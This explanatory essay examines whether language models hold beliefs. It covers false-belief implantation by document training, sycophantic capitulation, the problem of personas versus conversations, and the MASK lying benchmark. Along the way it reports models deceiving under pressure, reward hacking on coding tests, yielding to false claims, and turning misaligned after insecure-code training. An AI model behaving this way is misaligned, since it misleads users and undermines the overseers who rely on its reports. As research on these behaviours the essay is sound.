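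The probability that a model gave to a false claim before training was a fairly good predictor of how well the training would work. People are similar. Maria is easy to convince that her restaurant has moved, but not that it has never served food, because she would have to give up many other beliefs. The trouble Slocum and colleagues had with gravity is therefore some evidence that a model's ordinary beliefs about physics support each other.

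### Three ways the change can be shallow

Training a model on documents can change more than the beliefs it targets. Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026) found in *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* that it can also make the model treat unrelated fictions as real. After they trained Qwen3-14B on documents about invented companies and people, the model gave Harry Potter a 55% chance of being real, up from 1%. Putting a marker at the start of each training document, a method Slocum and colleagues used, roughly halved the model's average belief in fictional characters and companies.

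Training can also change what a model asserts without changing what it takes to be true. In *Knowingly Wrong*, Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026) trained copies of one model on false versions of 12 recent events. One group of copies was trained on answers from a model instructed to assert the falsehood and never admit that it was false. A second group was trained on answers from a model that had read a coherent story in which the falsehood was true. Every copy asserted the false version after training, but a truth probe indicated that most of the second group had come to favour the falsehood, while many of the first group still favoured the truth.

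The more strongly a copy still represented the truth, the more often it gave harmful or deceptive answers to unrelated questions. For 11 of the 12 events, copies trained on the story gave fewer such answers than copies trained on the instruction. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues suggest that a model misbehaves because it asserts things it doesn't believe. Their evidence is a correlation, so some other difference between the two kinds of training text might be responsible. Still, the two groups of copies asserted the same falsehoods, and the probe helped predict how their answers to other questions would differ.

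A third test is whether an implanted belief affects what the model learns next. Models that learn to cheat on coding tests, for example by making a program exit before the test runs, can start behaving badly in general. Developers can prevent this broader bad behavior by telling the model during training that cheating is acceptable in this case. Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, tried to get the same protection by training Llama 3.3 70B on about 56,000 documents that presented such cheating as a useful way for developers to find flaws in their tests.

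The model passed the behavioural tests of depth. It endorsed the new view when questioned, applied it in related tasks and defended it in debate. But after it learned to cheat, it behaved worse than cheating models that had never read the documents. Its misbehaviour scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 across training runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for those models. Documents did steer later learning when they linked cheating to ethical views that the model had not associated with cheating. Jose and Stastny conclude that this kind of training is better at adding new associations than at overriding old ones.

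This is good evidence that behavioural tests can overestimate how deep a change in belief goes, but weaker evidence that the model lacked the new belief. People can also hold a belief without all their reactions matching it. For example, someone who becomes convinced that house spiders are harmless may still flinch at one for years.

The tests also become less informative once developers train models to pass them. In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) trained a single model to treat any claim inside a special tag in its prompt as something it already knew. With 10,000 training claims, the model relied on a new claim without citing the prompt in 86% of its answers to simple questions, up from 9%. It was still more likely to back down under challenge than a model trained on documents about that particular claim. Rewarding it for not mentioning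 the prompt improved its scores, but Sutradhar and Roger note that it may only have learned not to mention where the claim came from.

They therefore looked inside the model as well, by translating activations in its middle layers into words. When the original model processed text that relied on a false claim, words such as "false" and "wrong" tended to appear, but these words were mostly absent in the trained models.

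### Arguing a model out of the shape of the Earth

If beliefs about gravity are hard to overwrite, some of a model's beliefs might be harder to change than others. The philosopher W. V. O. Quine compared a person's beliefs to a web, in which giving up one near the centre would force changes throughout. In *Do LLMs have core beliefs?*, Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla (2026) looked for such beliefs in language models. A core belief is one that many other beliefs depend on. Maria may be certain that she had soup on Tuesday, but that isn't a core belief, because almost nothing else she believes depends on it.

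They chose five propositions: the Earth is not flat, the Moon landings happened, evolution is true, Madrid is the capital of Spain, and 2 + 2 = 4. They regard the one about Madrid as the least central. Each conversation began with the model rejecting a false alternative, such as that Barcelona is the capital. A user then put pressure on it without offering any evidence about the proposition itself. There were four kinds of pressure:

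- *Epistemic*: the model only repeats its training data, which it can't check, so it doesn't know that the Earth is round.
- *Relational*: the model should trust the user, as a friend or partner, over the anonymous texts that trained it.
- *Concession exploitation*: the model has admitted some uncertainty, so it must now apply that uncertainty to the shape of the Earth.
- *Meta-argumentative*: the user ignores the model's arguments and criticises its habits, such as conceding a point and then gracefully changing the subject.

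Sokol and colleagues counted a model as having "capitulated" if it endorsed the false claim or explicitly suspended judgement. Expressing less confidence did not count, nor did an answer the model framed as hypothetical. They ran each conversation five times and recorded whether the model capitulated at least once.

Appeals to friendship and trust were enough to make all eight models in the first round, in October 2025, give in, usually within three to eight turns. The models included GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. GPT-4o went on to describe a flat world with a sun that circles overhead like a lamp.

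In February 2026 Sokol and colleagues tested eight successors, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6. Some of these resisted the appeals to friendship, rejected the user's premises and were willing to let the conversation fail. Philosophical arguments worked better on them. Typically a model first admitted that its confidence only reflected patterns in its training data, then applied this to the Earth or to arithmetic, and finally withdrew the claim. Every model eventually gave in, though the most resistant did so only after the user described their style of arguing.

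Sokol and colleagues conclude that these five propositions did not function as core beliefs under the conditions they tested. The models kept their position when they had a good reply to the user's argument and abandoned it when they didn't, so for them it was "argument all the way down". Someone with a core belief that the Earth is round would decide that the user's argument must be wrong, even if she couldn't find the mistake. Sokol and colleagues don't claim that the models have no core beliefs or that they lack an internal model of the world.

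### What giving way shows

Even this limited conclusion depends on what capitulation shows about belief. In the 1950s the psychologist Solomon Asch asked people which of three lines matched another in length, after several actors had all given the same wrong answer. Participants went along with the actors about a third of the time, and about three-quarters did so at least once. If one lapse were enough to rule out a firm belief, most participants would have had no firm belief about lines they could plainly see. Participants who wrote their answers privately conformed much less often.

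Suspending judgement is also different from endorsing a falsehood, though both counted as capitulation. David Hume could not refute his own sceptical arguments, but he still dined and played backgammon with his friends. A model that concedes it can't be certain the Earth is round may likewise keep relying on that belief, and only its later behaviour would show whether it does.

The models' weights also stayed the same. Each new conversation started with the same model rejecting the same falsehood, so whatever it had stored about the Earth was intact. At most, the pressure changed its judgement during that conversation. Treating capitulation as proof that a belief was missing would also lead to a strange result. Models trained on invented documents often defended the false claim that cakes should be baked at 450°F through a debate, so they would seem to believe it, while other models that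 gave in under pressure would seem to have no belief that 2 + 2 = 4.

We would also need to know how often models change their answers under pressure and how often they do so without it. Without the second figure, a researcher might mistake ordinary instability for deference. In *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026), models changed their answers 4–11% of the time when a user asked "Are you sure?" and 15–34% of the time when the user asserted something false. But *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (2026) reports that a version of OLMo-3 7B from early in training abandoned a verdict 46% of the time after a neutral message.

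Some changes may be reasonable. Suppose a user is twice as likely to object when the model is wrong as when it is right. If the model's credence in its answer is 0.6, its odds of being right are 1.5 to 1, and the objection should halve them to 0.75 to 1. Its credence falls to 0.43, so it ought to change its answer. If its credence is 0.99, the same objection should lower it only to 0.98. *It's Not Always Sycophancy* (2026) takes this approach and studies how conformity varies with the model's uncertainty. Uncertainty can't plausibly justify giving up 2 + 2 = 4, but it could explain many of the changes in more ordinary tests.

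Politeness is another explanation, and some evidence from inside models supports it. Pandey (2026), in *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway*, studied 12 open models and found a small set of attention heads that signal that a statement is wrong, both when the model judges the statement alone and when it is under pressure to agree with a user. Silencing these heads in Gemma-2-2B, a small model, raised its rate of agreement with users' false beliefs from 28% to 81% but barely changed its accuracy on factual questions. So these models seem to register that a statement is false before agreeing with it.

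Persuasion over a long conversation may work differently. According to *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026), information that a model represents as factual at the start of a conversation can be represented as non-factual by the end. This happens to information about the topics under discussion, while generic information mostly stays the same. If a user argues for many turns that the Earth is flat, a probe might therefore detect a real change in the model's activations. The model might now believe that the Earth is flat, or it might be tracking what counts as true in a fiction shared with the user.

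Researchers could separate these explanations by continuing the conversation after the model gives in. Suppose a model has agreed that 2 + 2 = 5. The user then mentions that two parcels arrived this morning and two more this afternoon, and asks the model to print a label for each. If it prints four labels, it is still relying on ordinary arithmetic. If it prints five, it may have stopped believing that 2 + 2 = 4, or it may still be pretending to agree with the user.

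To find out which, researchers could have a second person join the conversation and say she needs the labels for a real delivery, without hinting at how many she expects. A model that was being polite or playing along should now print four, while one that had lost the belief would have no reason to. Asch did roughly the same thing when he let people answer in private.

Sokol and colleagues suggest using probes to check whether a model's internal representations change at the moment it gives in. Researchers would need to compare the results with those from an equally long conversation in which the user and the model write a story about a flat Earth. If the probe readings changed by the same amount in both conversations, they would not be evidence that the model had lost a belief.

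To test whether a belief is *core*, researchers would also have to apply the same pressure to facts the model is equally sure of but that matter less, such as the year a minor bridge opened. If the model gave up those facts after two turns but held out for fifteen on the shape of the Earth, its belief about the Earth would have some of the protection that Sokol and colleagues were looking for, even though the model eventually abandoned it. They didn't make this comparison or try their script on people. They predict that people would more often than models admit they can't answer the argument and still believe that the Earth is round.

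## Whether the believer is the model, a persona or a conversation

A user asks a chatbot to play a doctor, and it explains that astronauts lose bone because they are weightless while they orbit the earth. In another conversation, someone asks the same chatbot to play a flat-earther, and it insists that nothing orbits the earth. One person who said both things would be contradicting herself, but two people who each said one would only be disagreeing. The same weights produced both answers, but that doesn't tell us whether they came from one believer.

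Many of the tests so far depend on whether the believer is the model, a persona or a conversation. A Dutch book that takes one bet from each of two conversations is a sign of incoherence only if the same believer accepted both bets. A model that gives up 2 + 2 = 4 under pressure will affirm it again in the next conversation, either because one believer has recovered its belief or because a second believer never lost it.

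Beckmann and Butlin list five standards that Chalmers uses to compare the candidates. Whatever we are talking to should process our words and produce the replies, last through the conversation, seem to have coherent beliefs and desires, actually have them, and be a single unified system. The standards don't all favor the same candidate.

### The model and the computers that run it

The trained model is the obvious candidate for the believer, because its weights hold what it learned. If engineers edit the weights so that the model places the Eiffel Tower in Rome, the change affects every later conversation.

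Chalmers rejects the model as the believer for three reasons. In his sense, a model is an abstract function that does nothing until a computer runs it. The model doesn't change during a conversation, although whatever we are talking to seems to learn what we tell it. And it behaves so differently in different contexts that no single set of beliefs and desires fits it.

The last reason is the most serious, but it isn't decisive. An actress can play a doctor one day and a flat-earther the next without changing her own beliefs, and we can find out what she believes by talking to her after the show. Someone who thinks the model is the believer needs to find behaviour or internal states that stay the same whichever character the model plays.

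A particular computer running the model is a worse candidate for the believer. A service may compute a conversation's first reply in New York, its second in Texas and its third in California, and each computer may handle many other conversations at the same time. The computer in Texas might be generating replies as both the doctor and the flat-earther, without having generated the first reply in either conversation.

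Beckmann and Butlin think a better candidate is the *virtual instance*, which is the model as it runs in one conversation, on whatever computers the service uses. *Are LLMs persisting interlocutors?* compares it to an online shopping cart, which is real and lasts from one page to the next, although no single computer contains it.

The philosopher Jonathan Birch thinks that the lasting conversational partner is an illusion. Each step is a separate piece of processing, he argues, and only the written record connects one step to the next. Beckmann and Butlin reply that much more than the text carries over. As the model processes each token, it stores numbers that it can consult when it processes later ones. When Llama 3 70B has processed 100 tokens and is working on the next, it can draw on

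8 × 80 × 100 = 64,000

links to earlier tokens (8 attention heads in each of 80 layers), and each link carries 128 numbers.

Some of this information works like a plan. Researchers asked Claude for a line to rhyme with "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". A feature for "rabbit" was already active before Claude began the line. If the conversation moves to another computer, the service usually rebuilds the stored numbers from the transcript. The same model will produce nearly identical numbers, so the plan to end with "rabbit" comes back.

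### The thread of a conversation

A conversation can also pass from one model to another without the user noticing, for example when a service sends easy questions to a fast model and hard ones to a reasoning model. Chalmers therefore prefers a candidate that persists through such changes, which he calls a *thread*. As Congdon quotes him, a thread is a series of instances in which each receives the previous one's conversation history as its context. In the abstract of a lecture, Chalmers describes our conversational partners as virtual entities bound to "conversation-based memory threads".

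The main difficulty is that a new model receives only the words. If the service switches models after "His hunger", the second model has to build its own internal states from the transcript, and might finish the line with "grew into a lifelong habit". Beckmann and Butlin conclude that such a conversation contains two minds, one after the other. Congdon imagines a service that alternates between two models with every token. He expects the text to remain coherent, but doubts that anything lasting is behind it.

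How much a switch between models matters for belief depends on what is in the transcript. Suppose the route planner reads that the bridge is closed, and the service then switches models. The second model can believe this too, because the notice is in the transcript. But if the first model had also concluded, without yet saying so, that the ring road would be jammed, that judgement is lost unless the second model reaches it again. An interpretationist could still attribute one set of beliefs to the whole thread if those beliefs predicted the thread's behaviour. A representationalist has more reason to say that the first model's beliefs ended with the switch.

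Goldstein also ties belief to the conversation, saying in his comment on the blog pauldfr that we should attribute beliefs and desires to agents "roughly individuated by the conversation". He suspects that much talk of role-play comes from a misguided search for one set of beliefs for the whole model. On his view, the doctor and the flat-earther are two agents, so they can disagree without either being incoherent. The drawback is that this view implies an enormous number of believers, most of which last a few minutes.

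In *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations*, Keeling and Street (2026) give a different reply to Birch. They argue that a character's mind arises between the user and the model, as each predicts what the other will say, rather than inside the models that simulate it, where Birch looks for it. On their view, the character can continue even if several models take turns simulating it.

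They compare this to a game of Dungeons and Dragons, in which Roberta plays the Ruthless Queen and Callum plays Cadenza the Bard. We could predict the game quite well from what the Queen believes and wants. But we can predict it better, and more simply, from what Roberta and Callum believe and want, so the game contains two minds and not four. Keeling and Street think chatbots are different, because nothing simpler than the character's beliefs and desires would predict the conversation as well. The character also differs in this way from Wilson, the volleyball that Chuck talks to in the film *Cast Away*.

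They claim only that this is plausible if something like Dennett's account of belief is right. Their comparison also suggests how they could be wrong. If we could better predict what a chatbot's villain will do from the chatbot's own beliefs and its role as a villain, then by their own standard the villain would have no more of a mind than the Queen.

### The persona

Beckmann and Butlin use "persona" for a stable character that a model returns to in many contexts, such as the helpful assistant. They suggest that a persona could be the believer either as the part of one conversation in which it is active or as the machinery in the model that produces it wherever it appears.

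The best evidence for personas is an accidental finding by Jan Betley and colleagues, who trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of insecure computer code. The model then gave misaligned answers, such as violent recommendations, to half of a set of unrelated questions, while versions trained on secure code gave none. Later work traced this to directions in the model's activations that act like personality settings. Training on insecure code had pushed the model towards an "evil" setting, which changed its answers on other subjects too.

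A persona may also change what a truth probe measures. Beckmann and Butlin cite findings that the directions marking claims as true or false and tasks as attractive or unattractive both depend on the current persona. For example, the direction for attractiveness is strongly active for writing a phishing email in the evil persona but only weakly active in the usual assistant. If truth directions work the same way, a researcher who probes the model during one conversation can't assume she has found what the model treats as true in every conversation.

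Beckmann and Butlin also tested how a persona persists during a conversation. They took a conversation in which Qwen 3 32B had drifted into claiming to be conscious, and edited the internal states stored from its earlier replies without changing the text. When asked who it was, the model called itself a "ghost in the machine" all ten times without the edit and a "language model" all ten times with it. This result is preliminary and comes from one model, but it suggests that a persona persists partly through the model's earlier internal states.

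If a change of persona creates a new believer, though, the new believer keeps the old one's memories, because it has access to everything earlier in the conversation. Beckmann and Butlin accept that this counts against the view. In the human case, Phineas Gage, a railroad worker, became impulsive and irreverent after an iron rod passed through his brain. People who knew him said that he was "no longer Gage", but we still think of him as one man whose character changed, partly because he kept his memories.

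If the believer is the machinery behind a persona, the helpful assistant would be one believer in thousands of conversations at once. If one user told it that a bridge was closed and another told it that the bridge was open, it would seem to believe both, even though neither conversation contains a contradiction.

### Make-believe on both sides

Perhaps the user is the only participant in a chatbot conversation who believes anything. Shanahan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that is prompted to sell cars for more than they are worth, and whose weights encode the cars' true values. They attribute the intention to deceive to a character that the model plays. They describe the model as "role play all the way down", meaning that, unlike an actor who plays the Joker, it has no beliefs of its own behind the character.

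Berger and Dung (2026), in *Mask or Mind?*, give an example that fits the role-play account very well. When asked what made it anxious, a GPT model described its heart racing and its palms sweating before a speech. It has no heart or palms, so it can't have been reporting its own experience. But Berger and Dung also complain that different role-play theories explain the same behaviour in different ways, and that their predictions are often unclear.

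The role-play account has difficulty with the car example, because the model has to use a car's real value to overcharge for it. If the model prices a £4,000 car at £5,000 and an £8,000 car at £9,000, then something in the model tracks the cars' values and guides the price. This meets much of what Herrmann and Levinstein require of a belief. The wish to cheat the customer may belong only to the character, but it is harder to say that of the information about the cars.

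Mallory (2023), in *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, argues that a chatbot's outputs are literally meaningless, but that users treat them as meaningful in a game of make-believe. People can learn real facts from such games. If someone tells you that the town of Crotone is on the arch of the Italian boot, you imagine Italy as a boot and learn where the town is. In the same way, you can learn from a chatbot that the capital of Burkina Faso is Ouagadougou.

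Mallory uses this to defend a secretary who became famous for talking to ELIZA, a chatbot from the 1960s. She had watched Joseph Weizenbaum write the program, but after a few exchanges with it she asked him to leave the room. Weizenbaum thought ELIZA could cause delusions in normal people. Mallory thinks the secretary was imagining a listener, much as a reader becomes absorbed in a novel.

This may well describe how many people use chatbots, but it doesn't show that chatbots lack beliefs. Mallory's argument is about whether their outputs mean anything, and he says that whether a network contains representations is a separate question. He also limits his claim to the chatbots that existed when he wrote. Make-believe requires someone to imagine, and when the planner reroutes a van overnight, there may be nobody reading its output.

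*Fictionalism about Personas* avoids this problem by treating the persona as a fiction that the model generates. It objects that people who think a model really has its persona's mental states can't explain how training would produce them. Post-training might explain this, since it can reward a model for tracking the truth and acting on it, but researchers would have to show that it had done so for a particular model.

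### Pretending to be the assistant, or being it

Chalmers replies differently to the role-play account. *Role-playing vs Self-modelling* quotes his comment in a Twitter exchange that "Claude doesn't role-play the assistant, it realizes the assistant." An actor playing a waiter carries plates to entertain an audience and stops when the play ends, but someone who has trained as a waiter and brings people their dinner is a waiter, even if he learned by copying others. Similarly, post-training may turn the helpful assistant from a part the model can play into what the system is.

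Jack Lindsey, who took the other side in the exchange, gave the example of a transcript in which someone asks John F. Kennedy when he was born. A model can continue it with "I was born in 1917", but it would be odd to say that the model had become Kennedy. If the model is only playing Kennedy, Lindsey suggested, perhaps it is only playing the assistant too.

*Role-playing vs Self-modelling* responds that the AI assistant character fits what the model encounters in the world much better than the Kennedy character does. A model that took itself to be Kennedy would find that it couldn't sign a check or phone his wife, as the real Kennedy could, but that it could write Python, which he could not. A model that takes itself to be an AI assistant finds the users, files and programming tools it should expect. Training on real tasks should therefore favour the assistant as a description of the system.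 This is an argument about what training is likely to do, and the post accepts that studies of models' internal states have found no clear difference between the two kinds of character.

Pretending and realizing should lead to different behaviour, however. Suppose a user asks the assistant to play a villain who poisons his enemies. If the assistant is only pretending, its own aims should still control what it does. It can threaten the hero, but it should refuse to give a recipe for a working poison, and it should drop the act if the user reports swallowing something and feeling ill. If the system has become the villain, it has no reason to refuse or to drop the act.

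Beckmann and Butlin report that Berczi and Kim found a difference of this kind with Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter books. A helpful assistant playing Voldemort refused harmful requests, but a model in which the researchers had induced the character more deeply did not. This weakens Congdon's objection that one prompt can reverse a model's quasi-beliefs, because the prompt reverses what the character says while the assistant's aims still determine what it will help with.

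Refusals are better evidence about aims than about beliefs. To test beliefs, the user could have the planner play a villain who swears that the closed bridge is open, then ask it mid-scene to route a real van. A planner that was pretending would route the van around the bridge. Truth readings taken inside models also changed only a little when the models played a historical figure, whereas Beckmann and Butlin cite evidence that the training that produced the evil persona changed these readings more broadly.

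These tests can show that the assistant is pretending to be Voldemort, but the model might also be pretending to be the assistant. In a 2026 post about personas, Anthropic describes two extreme views. On one, the model has its own agency and plays the assistant for reasons we can't understand. On the other, the model is like a simulation engine and the assistant is like a person inside the simulation. Evidence for the first view would be behaviour that served some other aim at the assistant's expense, just as the refusals serve the assistant's aims at Voldemort's expense.

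### Splitting a conversation in two

Smolin and Wilder measured how far separate instances of a model agree. They gave a model one case, such as a game of Werewolf, and asked it to reason about how likely a certain player was to be the werewolf, without asking for a number. They repeated this to get five different pieces of reasoning, then split the conversation into five branches after each one and asked for a probability in each branch. With 30 cases, this gave 750 answers in each of three domains for each of the two models, Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2.

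If the reasoning made no difference, answers that followed the same reasoning would be no more alike than answers that followed different reasoning. If it settled the matter, they would be identical. Smolin and Wilder measured where between these extremes the answers fell:

share due to reasoning = variance between groups / (variance between groups + variance within groups)

A group is the set of answers that follow one piece of reasoning. Suppose there are two groups of equal size. In the first, the model answers 0.6 and 0.8 equally often, and in the second, it answers 0.4 and 0.6 equally often. The group averages are 0.7 and 0.5, each 0.1 away from the overall average of 0.6, so the variance between groups is 0.1², or 0.01. Each answer is also 0.1 away from its own group's average, so the variance within groups is 0.01 too. The total variance is 0.02, and the share that comes from differences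 between groups is 0.01 / 0.02, or 0.5.

The real shares were also typically around 0.5, meaning that about half the variation in a model's answers to the same case came from which line of reasoning it had followed. Smolin and Wilder also tried to predict an instance's decisions from the probabilities it gave, and its probabilities from its decisions. The predictions worked to some extent when the two answers followed different pieces of reasoning, but they were generally better, sometimes much better, when both followed the same one.

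So the choice between the model and the instance depends on the purpose. Two copies of Maria who each spent an hour alone with the same murder mystery might suspect different people, but they would still agree about where the restaurant is. It makes sense to attribute beliefs learned in training to the model, and conclusions reached by reasoning to the instance that reached them. The share of 0.5 also comes from uncertain questions. A question like whether Paris is in France would produce hardly any variation to explain.

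The experiment didn't compare personas or threads, but researchers could adapt it to do so. They could have the model continue the same reasoning as the assistant in some branches and as a villain in others, then compare the bets each persona accepts. They could also give one model's unfinished reasoning to a second model to continue. If the second model's answers were as close to the first model's as the first model's were to each other, Chalmers's thread would be as useful for prediction as a single instance.

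### When a contradiction counts as a lie

Tests for lying have to assume something about the believer. In the MASK benchmark, Ren and colleagues compare what a model says under pressure with what it says when nobody is pressing it. Each of the 1,500 examples concerns a claim with a known answer, such as whether the American poverty rate in 2020 was above 5% (it was 11.4%). The test works as follows:

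1. A pressure prompt gives the model a reason to say something false, for instance in a press statement.
2. Neutral prompts ask about the same claim three times. If it is a yes-or-no claim, two indirect questions check that the model's answers are consistent.
3. Another model reads all the replies and works out which answer each one commits to.
4. A program compares them. If the model's neutral answers agree with each other but its answer under pressure contradicts them, the program records a lie.

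If the neutral answers are inconsistent, the program records that the model has no belief. It also records evasive answers separately, and counts neither case as a lie. When Ren and colleagues labeled 150 examples by hand, their labels matched the automatic ones 86.4% of the time. Among ten well-known models in early 2025, the rate of lying ranged from 27% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63% for Grok 2.

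The belief and the statement come from different conversations. If each conversation is a separate agent, as Goldstein suggests, the contradiction is a lie only if the second agent shares the first one's belief. That assumption is reasonable for the poverty rate, because both agents draw on the same weights. It is riskier for a conclusion that depends on reasoning, since Smolin and Wilder's instances often reached different conclusions.

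*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) argues that role-play makes deception labels uncertain even when the facts are clear. In one MASK example, the prompt casts the model as a secret service agent who knows about a security breach, and the President asks whether the documents are secure. Gemini 2.5 Pro said they were, but it also described itself snapping to attention and keeping its face a mask of calm. MASK would label the answer dishonest. Smith and colleagues think Gemini was probably writing fiction, in which case it may not have been trying to deceive anyone.

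Smith and colleagues found other signs that Gemini treated such prompts as fiction. When they asked it who had most likely written the prompts, it often named an AI safety researcher, which it rarely did for prompts from real users. When they told it that it could stop role-playing and asked it about itself, it almost always dropped the role and said that it was Gemini. They acknowledge that these questions may themselves have suggested the idea of fiction.

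A prompt can also change what a model believes. Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, another company's model, and found it very hard to get Gemini to say otherwise. Telling it to *pretend* to be Qwen did not have this effect. They conclude that the first prompt probably changed Gemini's belief about what it was. If so, Gemini was honestly mistaken when it said "I am Qwen", but a test that compared this statement with Gemini's usual answer would count the statement as a lie.

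A customer who overpays for a car loses the same amount whether the model selling it lied or only played a character who lies. But the difference matters to a developer who has to predict what the model will do next. If the model deceives people only when a prompt casts it as a deceiver, controlling the prompts will prevent most of the harm. If it has aims of its own and knows that what it says is false, it may also deceive people without such a prompt.

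Developers could try to tell role-play, a changed belief and real lying apart by splitting the conversation after the pressure prompt. In one branch, the President asks about the documents. In the other, someone outside the story asks whether the prompt described a breach. A model that was role-playing should say that it did, and one whose belief had changed should say that it didn't. But a model that was really lying might admit the breach to the outsider, whom it has no reason to deceive, which would look like role-play. Or it might keep up the lie in both branches, which would look like a changed belief. So the developers would also need to see what the model does when it has to act on the truth.
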